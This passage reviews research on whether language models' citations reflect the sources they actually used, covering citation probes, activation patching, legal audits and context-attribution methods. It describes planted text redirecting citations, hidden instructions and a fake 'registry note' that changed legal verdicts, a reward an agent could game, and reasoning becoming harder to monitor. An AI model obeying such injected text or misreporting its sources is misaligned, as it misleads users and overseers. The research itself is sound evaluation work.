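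The main test gave the following rates. The first column of results is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other three are for search agents that other researchers had trained from it:

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
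| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On the first three datasets, which all use Wikipedia, the base model followed the planted words in 145 of 1,123 cases, about one in eight. With the same model and prompt, the rate was three to five times lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web text and has longer answers. A rate from one dataset therefore doesn't describe the model well.

These rates are also far below the 57% for Command R+, but both the models and the citation rules differed. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the doctored passage had to displace the original source, whereas Command R+ could cite both. The topic of the doctored passage also mattered much less in the rerun. On Natural Questions, a doctored passage from an unrelated question still received 10.8% of citations, compared with 14.0% for one retrieved for the question.

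### Training on correct answers

The three agents learned to search and answer through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewards were based on comparing the final answer with a reference answer, and R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. An agent trained to get answers from documents might also learn to cite the right ones.

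Khan and Bhuyan found no sign of this. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any dataset. R-Search scored higher on all four, and significantly so on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). Their explanation is that an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still earns the full reward, so training does not push it to change how it cites.

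The experiment could reliably detect a change of about seven points. That is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement there. For Search-R1 on that dataset, the interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse.

The agents had learned to search in several rounds, but in this test they received five fixed passages and couldn't look for more. Agents that run their own searches may behave differently. Search-R1 also replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' rates come from different sets of questions.

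Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the probe to the reward, so that an agent loses points whenever its citation follows planted words. This would take few resources, since the check needs no human or second model. However, an agent could earn that reward by learning to ignore stray fragments at the end of a passage, without becoming any more likely to cite what it used.

### What a moved citation proves

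Khan and Bhuyan conclude from the Ledger case that four planted words were enough to make the model cite a source it had not used. They acknowledge that the model could instead have been following the prompt, which told it to answer only from the passages, since the cartoon summary did contain the words of the claim after the planting. The planted words, "Heath Ledger plays the", come right after a sentence about the Joker and nearly state the answer, so a hurried human might cite the summary too. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often each interpretation fits.

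A wrong citation after a tester alters a passage does not show that the original citation was unfaithful. Suppose the nurse's model takes "three days" from the last-dose sentence and cites the leaflet. A tester then appends "days before major surgery" to a passage about tooth extractions, and on the second run the model cites that passage. The second citation is wrong, even though the first was faithful.

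Concluding that the first citation was unfaithful requires assuming that the planted words change only the citation and not how the model reaches its answer. Wallat and colleagues state this assumption and say that testing it would require looking inside the model. If the words "Heath Ledger" in the cartoon summary helped the model produce his name on the second run, the summary partly caused the answer, although it was still poor evidence for it.

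The probe can also miss post-rationalization. A model that answers from memory and then cites the best-fitting passage will keep citing the article about Ledger as long as it fits better than the doctored summary. The probe would record no failure, even though the model used neither passage.

The 14.0% on Natural Questions therefore measures how often a few words can redirect a citation. It is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations. When a citation was redirected, the model's choice of source depended on wording that added little or no support, which is reason enough not to treat a citation as a record of where an answer came from.

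Abbas and colleagues tested for a different failure, in which the answer doesn't depend on the passages at all. They changed a value in the passages and checked which value the model repeated. Their results show that the presence of a citation doesn't indicate whether a claim came from the passages. In the four models with at least three billion parameters, 187 of the 199 claims that kept the original value (94%) carried a citation, compared with 95% of the claims that followed the edited passages. All 187 citations pointed to passages from which the researchers had removed the original value.

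A model doesn't always answer from memory when it could, though. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of these. In one answer, it dated the release of the first iPhone to 1967 and cited two passages. Similarly, the model in the Ledger case could probably have named the actor who played the Joker from memory, but it may still have used the article.

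### How one model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to look for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that make it start a citation. An activation is a vector that the network computes for a token at one of its layers. The researchers run the model on two slightly different prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. If it does, the activation carries information that affects that output.

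In one example, a model answers a question about the capital of Uganda in two runs, each time by continuing the sentence "The capital of Uganda is". In the first run, the document states "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". In the second, an irrelevant statement of the same form replaces the document. The prompt asks the model to cite the document if it is relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. After "Kampala", the model should therefore produce either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

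For each run, let *d* be the model's raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. The effect of copying an activation from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the copied activation changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

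The first layer enriches the representation of "Uganda" in the document, and the network soon passes this information to "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but the activation at this word depends on whether the document mentioned Uganda. Swapping that activation could restore the citation or break it. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this activation as an internal mark that the document covers what the question asks about.

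Many components in the middle layers then contribute to the decision. Corrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. But no single head could restore it, and typical gains were only 10–30%. The model seems to cite only when several conditions hold at once.

Van Dort and Heuss did not find the activation at the answer, "Kampala", to be among the strongest influences on the model's decision to cite the document. They had expected it to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. They suggest that a name-matching process can produce the citation while another process produces the answer. A 20% increase in the strength of the components they had identified restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Weakening similar components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted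 citations but slightly reduced the number of correct answers.

The answer token played some part, though a weaker one than Van Dort and Heuss expected. They also describe signals from earlier layers gathering at this token late in the network, and call a correct answer token necessary but not sufficient for a citation.

The design may also have favoured name matching. The irrelevant documents had the same structure as the relevant ones but were about other things, so the names were the most obvious difference between the two runs. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. If the model cited that document too, it would be much stronger evidence of a shallow heuristic.

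The study covers one eight-billion-parameter model reading a single short document. The patching experiments test whether the model cites at all, not which of several passages it chooses. In the Ledger case, the cartoon summary already shared the names Batman and Joker with the question, but Qwen cited it only after the planting, so matching names can't fully explain the citation.

Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they cannot say how far answering and citing overlap. One of their results is weak evidence of some overlap. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents, strengthening the citation components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, and the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%.

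### Naming a legal authority and depending on it

In legal questions, the cited source is often a rule or precedent that the prompt already mentions. Sadhu, Arora and Seth, in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on the authority it names. They gave seven open models (8 to 70 billion parameters) the facts of a case and asked, for example, whether Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, had been violated. They then asked whether the same facts violated Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment. They told the models to name the authority they relied on, and the models named the correct one in 66.7–100% of their answers.

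| Benchmark | What the researchers changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD (choosing a court's holding) | The name of the precedent, to "Doe v. Roe" | 0–21.7% |
| ECHR and SCOTUS (court cases) | The article, or the area of law | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI (confidentiality agreements) | The contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% |

The low figures for CaseHOLD may be less serious than they look, because the excerpt around the name could contain everything needed to choose the right holding. A careful lawyer might also give the same answer with the name blanked out. In the other benchmarks, changing the article or obligation changes the question, but the right answer may be "no" both times.

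Sadhu and colleagues dealt with this by looking separately at cases in which the two questions have different correct answers, so that a perfect model would always change its verdict. ContractNLI had twelve such cases per model, and the models changed 50.0–66.7% of their verdicts. This still doesn't show that they ignored the obligation, because they also made many ordinary mistakes. Their accuracy on the full ContractNLI sample was only 57.7–76.7%. If a model answers each of two such questions correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gives different verdicts with probability

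$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For that range of accuracy, the formula gives 51–64%, almost exactly what the researchers observed. Models that tried to apply the obligation and often misjudged it could have produced the same result.

The verdicts depended to some extent on the authority. Five models changed 31.0–58.6% of their verdicts when the question switched from Article 8 to Article 3, but only 13.8–23.3% when the question about Article 8 was reworded. With thirty cases per model, most differences between individual models are too uncertain to interpret.

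The audit also decoded the models' internal activations at the end of each sentence to estimate when the verdict had settled. In the European cases, the models always named the article before that point. This seems to be weak evidence against the idea that they decide first and cite afterwards, because the prompt contained the article and required the models to name it, so they usually did so in their opening sentence. A more direct test would be to edit the written reasoning and check whether the verdict changes too. Written reasoning may also reveal less as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that oversight is getting more difficult. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, and did so without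 any written working.

In a last experiment, Sadhu and colleagues added a fake "registry note" to the facts of the European cases, instructing the model to find a violation whatever the facts were. The five models found a violation in 73.3–96.4% of cases. Many of these verdicts would have been the same without the note, but it changed the verdict in 18.5–41.4% of cases. A reviewer who saw only the verdict and the correctly named article could not tell which verdicts the note had changed.

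## Working out afterwards which sources an answer depended on

Defenders of end-to-end models have a strong reply to the problems with citations, because nobody has to rely on what a model cites. The model can remain end-to-end and read every source, while a separate program removes sources from the context and measures how the answer changes. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this task context attribution. They look for the sources that caused a statement, whether or not those sources support it. If a model makes a statement because it misread a sentence, a good method should identify that sentence.

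The simplest method is leave-one-out. It takes a question *Q*, a context *C* divided into *d* sources (passages, sentences or even words), and the finished response *R*. A language model can compute the probability of an existing text in one run, without writing it again. The score of source *s<sub>i</sub>* is the drop in log-probability when that source is missing:

$$\text{score}_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s_i, Q)$$

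Suppose the nurse asks what to do before a tooth extraction, and the system answers "skip one dose". The model gives this answer a probability of 0.90 with the whole Corvaban leaflet, 0.03 without the sentence about extractions, and 0.88 without the sentence about restarting the drug. The two sentences score ln(0.90/0.03) = 3.4 and ln(0.90/0.88) = 0.02, so the answer depended on the sentence about extractions and hardly at all on the one about restarting. The method takes *d* + 1 runs for a text of *d* sentences, or 99 for an article of 98 sentences.

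### Fitting a simple model to random removals

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, needs fewer runs. It draws a random pattern *v* of zeros and ones, in which each source has an even chance of staying in the context. The language model then computes the probability *f(v)* of the original response from whatever remains. After *n* such runs, the method fits a linear model that predicts the effect of a removal:

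$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\log\frac{f(v_j)}{1-f(v_j)} - b - w\cdot v_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

The logarithm turns a probability into a number without upper or lower limits, which suits a linear model. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to zero. The remaining weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the score of source *i*.

In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to estimate a weight for each of 98 sentences. So few measurements can't normally determine that many weights, but the method works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which reuses the procedure, also notes this.

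Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sources to see how far the probability of the response fell, and by checking whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of new random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on two small models. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller repeated the ranking test in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026). With Llama 3 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 on Wikipedia questions from TyDi QA and 0.87 on HotpotQA. With the larger Qwen3-32B, it was 0.90 on TyDi QA and 0.77 on HotpotQA.

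Both tests show that the scores predict what happens when sources are removed, but not that removing a source reveals what the model used when all the sources were present. The effect of removing a source most closely matches the model's use of it when that source is the only possible cause of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context, and in the cases where the model obeyed them, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. No other source contained that instruction, and the model could hardly have produced the response from memory.

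### Two sources for the same fact

The Corvaban leaflet gives the three-day rule twice, in its title and in the sentence about the last dose. Suppose the model answers "three days" whenever its input includes at least one of them, and never when both are missing. The value is 1 when the model gives this answer and 0 when it doesn't. Removing only the title leaves the sentence, so the value stays at 1 and the title scores 1 − 1 = 0. The sentence also scores 0, so by these scores the answer didn't depend on any part of the leaflet.

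The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, solves part of this problem. It adds the sources to an empty context one at a time, credits each source with the change it brings, and averages the credit over every possible order. If *N* is the set of all *d* sources and *v(S)* is the value with only the sources in *S* present, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

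Whichever comes first, the title or the sentence, raises the value from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each source a credit of (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

With enough random removals and no penalty, ContextCite's linear weights give the same result here. The value is always 1 when the title is present and averages 1/2 when it is absent, so the title's weight is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. (On the logarithmic scale the numbers are different, but the proportions are the same.)

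| What two sources A and B contain | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) | Linear weight (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A states the answer | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Each states the answer | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| The answer requires both | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The last row corresponds to a nurse who asks about a hip replacement and needs two sentences, one saying that it is major surgery and another giving the number of days. Shapley values are the same in this case as in plain repetition, but leave-one-out scores differ, so it makes sense to compute both. The results of the two averaging methods also grow further apart as more passages repeat the answer. If five passages state it, each has a Shapley value of 1/5 but a linear weight of only 1/16, which a user could easily mistake for irrelevance.

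Exact Shapley values require running the model on every subset of the sources, which means 1,024 runs for ten passages and more than 10<sup>29</sup> for 98 sentences. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the usual shortcut of averaging each source's contribution over a sample of random orders in which the sources are added. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes exact values, but for a nearest-neighbour lookup that stands in for the language model. Trinh and colleagues compared TokenShapley's scores with the effects of actually removing sources on HotpotQA, and found a correlation of only 0.12 for Llama 3 8B.

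Even exact Shapley values don't show which copy the model used, because they only divide credit according to a rule. Suppose the model uses only the title when both copies are present, and uses the sentence when the title is removed. Every removal would produce the results above, so the sentence would receive half the credit for an answer the model produced without using it.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about an answer's source. Covering one region of a document shows whether the answer needs that region, and covering every copy of the fact stated there shows whether the answer depends on that fact. Covering regions, in any combination, cannot show which copy of the fact the model read.

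In a sample of 154 questions about long documents, 19.5% relied on a fact that was also stated outside the annotated evidence. Among questions about financial reports, including some from an earlier sample, the share was 54%. When a fact had a copy in the input and GPT-6.1 Sol had answered the question correctly, it still answered 93.8% of these questions correctly with the annotated region covered, but only 53.1% with every known copy covered. Across four models, testing a single region missed the dependence on the fact for 41–56% of such correct answers. Each model's figures come from only 25 to 32 answers, but the effect is far larger than the 4–10% that resulted from covering an equal area of random lines.

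ContextCite divided the credit among the copies, much as expected from the arithmetic. The annotated block received about a third of the score it would have had without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The obvious remedy is to cover all copies together, but this requires finding them first. An automatic detector by Yuan and colleagues found about 55% of the pages with copies, and 68% of the pages it flagged contained a copy.

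Much of the recent work tries to make leave-one-out cheaper, which doesn't help with redundancy. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the scores, partly by running a smaller model in place of the one under study, at some cost in accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm estimates all the scores to within an error proportional to ε using on the order of

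$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

runs, and no algorithm of the same general kind can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes that the model's output responds smoothly when sources fade out gradually, and Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B. But even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out scores would still be 0 for both the title and the sentence.

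### Measuring influence inside the model

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoid removing sources one by one. Their method, MIRAGE, first looks for the words in the answer that depend on the context at all. For each token *y<sub>i</sub>*, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the retrieved documents, keeping the answer so far the same:

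$$m_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\,i}_{\text{ctx}} \,\|\, P^{\,i}_{\text{no-ctx}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The simplest version of MIRAGE flags tokens whose *m<sub>i</sub>* is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer.

The second step asks which words in the documents caused the shift. For a flagged token, MIRAGE finds the token *y<sub>i</sub>*<sup>∖c</sup> that the model would have preferred without the documents. It then calculates how sensitive the gap between the two probabilities is to each context token *c<sub>j</sub>*:

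$$a_{ij} = \big\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\big(p(y_i) - p(y_i^{\setminus c})\big) \big\rVert_2$$

In one example, the word "few" in a document makes the model write "smaller" instead of "PC". MIRAGE keeps the highest-scoring context tokens, such as the top 5%, and cites the documents they come from. For each flagged token, MIRAGE needs two forward runs and one backward run (the kind used in training). It also needs access to the model's weights, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

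The researchers compared the results with human annotations in five languages. Without any tuning on annotated examples, MIRAGE agreed with the annotators in 83.4% of cases. An 11-billion-parameter model that checks whether a document implies an answer agreed in 84.2%, using machine translation. On long answers from the ELI5 dataset, MIRAGE's citations had an F1 score of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for citations that the model Zephyr wrote itself. With LLaMA 2 the difference was small, at 27.6 for MIRAGE and 26.0 for the model's own citations.

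The annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, and an automatic support checker scored the ELI5 citations, so these figures measure support, not faithfulness. A method that correctly traced an answer to a document the model had misread would lose points.

In one of the paper's examples, Zephyr generated a sentence saying that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. According to a retrieved document, entering the code stops the siren. MIRAGE cited nothing, and Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the document doesn't support the sentence. But the document mentions both the code and the keypad, so Zephyr may well have based the sentence on it and got the meaning wrong. If so, a faithful attribution should have cited the document.

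### Removal as a training reward

Instead of testing every answer, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal to train a model to cite better. For a statement *r* and a set of cited sentences *E*, they measure how far the probability of *r* drops without the cited sentences, and how well it holds up with those sentences alone. The full context appears in both measurements and cancels when they are added:

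$$\begin{aligned}\text{reward} &= \big[\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)\big] + \big[\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)\big]\\ &= \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)\end{aligned}$$

The model proposes ten citations for each statement, about five of them distinct on average, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. This takes two runs per distinct candidate. The researchers also trained the model to prefer the winning citations over its original ones, using 2,000 pairs of documents and questions. After this training, the model can cite well without extra runs.

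The starting model had a citation F1 of 73.8 on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of long documents. Choosing among candidates alone raised this to 77.5, training alone raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. ContextCite, applied to a related model, scored 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256.

GPT-4o assigned these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statement, so they again measure support. The reward itself comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but it has the same redundancy problem. Suppose the model gives "three days" a probability of 0.90 when its input contains the leaflet's title, the last-dose sentence or both, and 0.05 when it contains neither. Citing only the sentence then gives a reward of ln(0.90/0.90) = 0, while citing both gives ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.9. The reward therefore favours citing every copy, regardless of which one the model used.

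The trained model also goes back to writing citations one token at a time. It predicts which citation would do best in a removal test, without running that test on the answer.

### What the model already knew

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected context attribution to reveal when an answer came from parametric memory, because no source would receive a high score. But a source can also score low because another source contains the same information, or because the model used it but could have answered without it. In the substitution tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed an edited passage even when it could produce the original value from memory. If a tester had removed the unedited passage instead, the model could have given the same value from memory, and the passage would have scored close to zero even though it controlled the answer.

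Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts and applied four attribution methods before and after the training. Each question came with six passages, three from those texts and three from texts the model had not seen in fine-tuning. The rankings changed considerably, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. The scores were also barely better than guessing at telling the two kinds of passage apart, since the best method was right 52% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time. This second test is harsher than it needs to be, because it checks whether the scores identify passages from the training data, and a model may still use a passage it has seen before.

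Abbas and colleagues tested this more directly, using their edited passages to determine which claims came from memory. They scored ten methods by how often each ranked a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, where 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out scored 0.54–0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, which they tried only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51.

The best methods compared the model's predictions with and without the context at the exact token in dispute, and scored 0.79 on average. Their success came mostly from detecting what the model already knew. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without the passages, one such method's score fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Flagging suspicious claims did more harm than good when false alarms counted as much as misses, because more than half the flags were wrong.

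Shapley values don't show how much of an answer came from the model's memory either. Suppose the model gives "three days" a probability of 0.80 without the leaflet and 0.90 with it. The Shapley values of the leaflet's sentences add up to the difference, 0.10. The other 0.80 is the probability when the model has only its memory to use, so it doesn't measure how much the model relied on memory when it also had the leaflet. In that case, the model may have copied the answer from the leaflet and used its memory very little.

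*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trains small classifiers to detect whether a model's answer came from the context or from its memory. When the context was irrelevant, the classifiers attributed 92% of known answers to memory. They did worse when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's exact words. When memory and context could each supply the answer, they attributed 87.1% of answers to the context, but it is hard to tell how many of these attributions were right.

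### Crossing citations with influence

*ProvenAI* combines leave-one-out with an ordinary citation check. The system retrieves ten passages for a HotpotQA question, and the small model Qwen2.5-3B writes an answer with citations. The system then removes each passage in turn, generates a new answer, and assigns one of four verdicts:

| | Removal changes the output enough | Removal changes it less |
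|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

The software doesn't provide token probabilities, so the influence score compares the outputs directly:

$$\phi(r_i) = 0.8\,\Delta_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{citations}}$$

Each Δ ranges from 0, when the two sets of words or citations are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. This comparison can miss a source's influence, because the answer's probability might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 while its words stay the same.

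Of the answers to 7,405 questions, 53.53% were correct, while citation fidelity averaged 71.55%. Citation fidelity here measures how well the cited titles match the ones the annotators expected, not faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The gap suggests that the model often found the right articles but still answered incorrectly, although strict answer matching probably accounts for part of it.

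These results do not cover influence. Measuring it takes about eleven runs per question, one with all ten passages and one with each passage removed, so the full set would have needed about 81,000 runs instead of 7,405. The only evidence on influence is a case study of one question, whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two expected articles. But the removal test labelled one of them as used and the other as a hallucinated citation, and it found seven uncited passages influential.

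This result may show only that the small model rephrases its answer whenever the prompt changes, rather than the gap between citation and influence that the paper describes. Removing almost any passage replaced nearly all the words in the answer. The average score was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so no passage, including the "hallucinated" one, can have scored below about 0.65. The threshold for "influential" is normally the median score of the ten passages, so a passage can fall below it and still have a large effect. A control that altered the prompt without removing any information would have shown how much of the effect came from rephrasing.

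A well-controlled removal test estimates how much a particular answer from a model depended on the sources it was given. This is useful to the nurse's hospital while it still has the same model and passages. If either has changed three months later, a review board can't repeat the test. A stored score would give the board the test's result, but not the steps that produced the answer.

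## Distilling evidence for a given answer, step by step

A review board that can't repeat a removal test needs records of how a system arrived at its evidence. Chen and colleagues' Grow-and-Clip algorithm can produce such records. Given a question, a context and an answer that another system has chosen, it reduces the context to a short text that supports the answer. It never runs the other system, so the board could follow the derivation even after the vendor had replaced that system.

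Most earlier methods showed whole sentences as evidence. Chen and colleagues give an example in which two such sentences contain 37 words, only 16 of which are relevant to the question. Their algorithm therefore selects individual words. The resulting evidence should be informative enough to support the answer, but also concise and readable.

### Five modules

The first module looks for answer-oriented sentences. A reader built on the language model RoBERTa receives the context's sentences one at a time until it predicts the given answer, and the module keeps the sentences read so far. If the reader never predicts the answer, the module keeps the sentences that brought it closest. The paper's description implies that the module keeps every sentence up to the stopping point, but a diagram in the paper shows it keeping only the second sentence and the last. If two sentences state the answer,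 the module can stop at the first, even if the answering model relied on the second.

The second module selects words relevant to the question. It removes words such as "who", "did" and "the" from the question and looks up the rest in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A word in the kept sentences becomes a clue word if it matches a question word or is a synonym, an antonym or a related term of the same kind, as "aspirin" is to "ibuprofen".

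The third module builds a parse tree, in which every word is attached to the word it depends on grammatically, called its parent. It gives each link a weight taken from the attention in RoBERTa's first layer. The fourth module keeps only the clue words, the answer words, and the parents of both. This usually leaves several small, unconnected trees, called the "evidence forest".

The last module grows these trees into one and then clips it. It first picks the small tree whose root has the highest attention weight to its parent, adds the parent and the parent's other branches, and repeats this until all the trees are connected. Then it scores the text that would remain after removing each branch that contains no clue word or answer word, and cuts the branch whose removal gives the highest score. It repeats this for *M* cuts, a number fixed in advance, and puts the remaining words back in their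 original order.

| Module | What it can leave on record | What its choices rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-oriented sentences | The sentences kept, and the answer predicted at each step | A neural reader |
| Question-relevant words | Pairs of matching words | WordNet |
| Weighted parse tree | The tree, with a number on each link | A statistical parser and neural attention |
| Evidence forest | The positions of the words kept | A fixed rule applied to the tree |
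| Growing and clipping | Each addition, each possible cut and its score | Attention weights and three scores |

A pharmacist could check the pairs of matching words without knowing anything about neural networks. The attention weights are harder to check because a link's weight, such as 0.32, comes with no reason. The published formula doesn't quite produce these weights either, since it gives a vector for each word, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they turned the vectors into one number per link.

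### Three scores and their sum

The clipping step needs a way to compare texts. Chen and colleagues measure informativeness by giving the evidence *e* to the RoBERTa reader and comparing the answer it predicts, *â*, with the given answer *a*. If the two have *n* words in common, and *L* stands for length in words, the F1 score is

$$I(e) = \frac{2n}{L(\hat a) + L(a)}$$

If the given answer is "three days" and the reader predicts "three days before", the score is 4/5. Conciseness is the reciprocal of the evidence's length, provided that the evidence is longer than the answer:

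$$C(e) = \begin{cases} 1/L(e) & \text{if } L(e) > L(a) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Readability is the reciprocal of perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between five equally likely words. The reciprocal works out as the geometric mean of the word probabilities:

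$$R(e) = \frac{1}{\text{PPL}(e)} = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L(e)} p(e_j \mid e_1, \dots, e_{j-1})\Big)^{1/L(e)}$$

The total is a weighted sum:

$$H(e) = \alpha I(e) + \beta R(e) + \gamma C(e), \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$$

The highest possible total is 1 − γ/2, or 0.83 with equal weights, rather than the 1 that Chen and colleagues describe as the best possible evidence. The shortest answer has one word, so the shortest valid evidence has two, and conciseness cannot exceed 1/2. The lowest total is minus infinity, rather than the 0 they describe as the worst, because a text no longer than its answer receives that score.

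Conciseness barely affects the total, since cutting a text from 20 words to 19 raises its conciseness score only from 0.050 to 0.053. Most of the shortening must come from the earlier modules and the fixed number of cuts, while the other two scores largely determine which branch to cut.

The readability score needs the probability of each word given the words before it. Chen and colleagues write that they base the score on the same RoBERTa reader, but RoBERTa is an encoder trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Training it as a reader also changes its output. *BERT* (2018), which introduced this type of network, adds only two vectors for question answering, and these estimate how likely each word is to start or end the answer. Such a reader can estimate how likely "Corvaban" is to begin the answer, but not how likely it is to follow "Patients on".

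The usual substitute comes from Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*. They hide each word in turn, let the original network predict it from all the others, and combine the results into a pseudo-perplexity:

$$\text{PPPL}(e) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L(e)}\sum_{j} \log p(e_j \mid e_{\setminus j})\Big)$$

This might work well here, because Salazar and colleagues found that such scores distinguish acceptable from unacceptable sentences better than the left-to-right model GPT-2. However, Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that the method overrates words missing from the network's vocabulary. The network splits such a word into pieces, and the visible pieces help it guess the hidden one. A drug name like Corvaban would be a typical case. Chen and colleagues don't mention a substitute, so an auditor could not recompute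 a stored readability score from the published description.

A more basic weakness of informativeness is that a reader may predict an answer from a text that doesn't support it. Man, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *KEEP-Bench* to judging shortened texts by the answers they produce. The reader may know the answer from training, or the question may have a shortcut. Re-predicting the answer still catches many cases of lost evidence. In their pilot test, readers scored over 80 percentage points lower with texts that had lost or distorted evidence than with texts that preserved it.

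### The Super Bowl example

Chen and colleagues work through the question "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?" and the answer "Denver Broncos". The AFC and NFC are the two conferences of the National Football League, and their champions meet in the Super Bowl. The first module keeps one sentence, in which the AFC champion, the Denver Broncos, beat the NFC champion, the Carolina Panthers, 24–10 to win their third title.

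The clue words include "Football", "AFC", "NFC", "Super" and "Bowl". The algorithm then has three small trees to grow. Two have the word "Conference" as their root, one for each conference, with attention weights to their parents of 0.2767 (AFC) and 0.2037 (NFC). The third has the root "title" and the highest weight, 0.3230, so the algorithm extends that tree to its parent, "earn". It repeats this step until all the trees are joined under the verb "defeated".

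The record already reveals a slip in the paper. Chen and colleagues call the tree under "title" the answer tree, but the numbered positions show that the answer words, "Denver" and "Broncos", are elsewhere in the sentence.

The algorithm then compares four possible cuts:

| Branch removed | Total score of the remaining text |
|---|---|
| "24–10" | 0.7006 |
| "Carolina" | 0.6572 |
| The full stop | 0.6439 |
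| "to" | 0.6145 |

It removes the result of the game and then stops, because *M* is 1 in this example. The distilled evidence begins "Football Conference (AFC) champion Denver Broncos defeated", introduces the Carolina Panthers in the same way, and ends with "to earn Super Bowl title". It also lacks "American", "National" and "their third". None of these was among the four possible cuts, so a reader with only a log of the cuts could not tell why they are missing. They presumably never entered the tree, since they are neither clue words nor parents of clue words.

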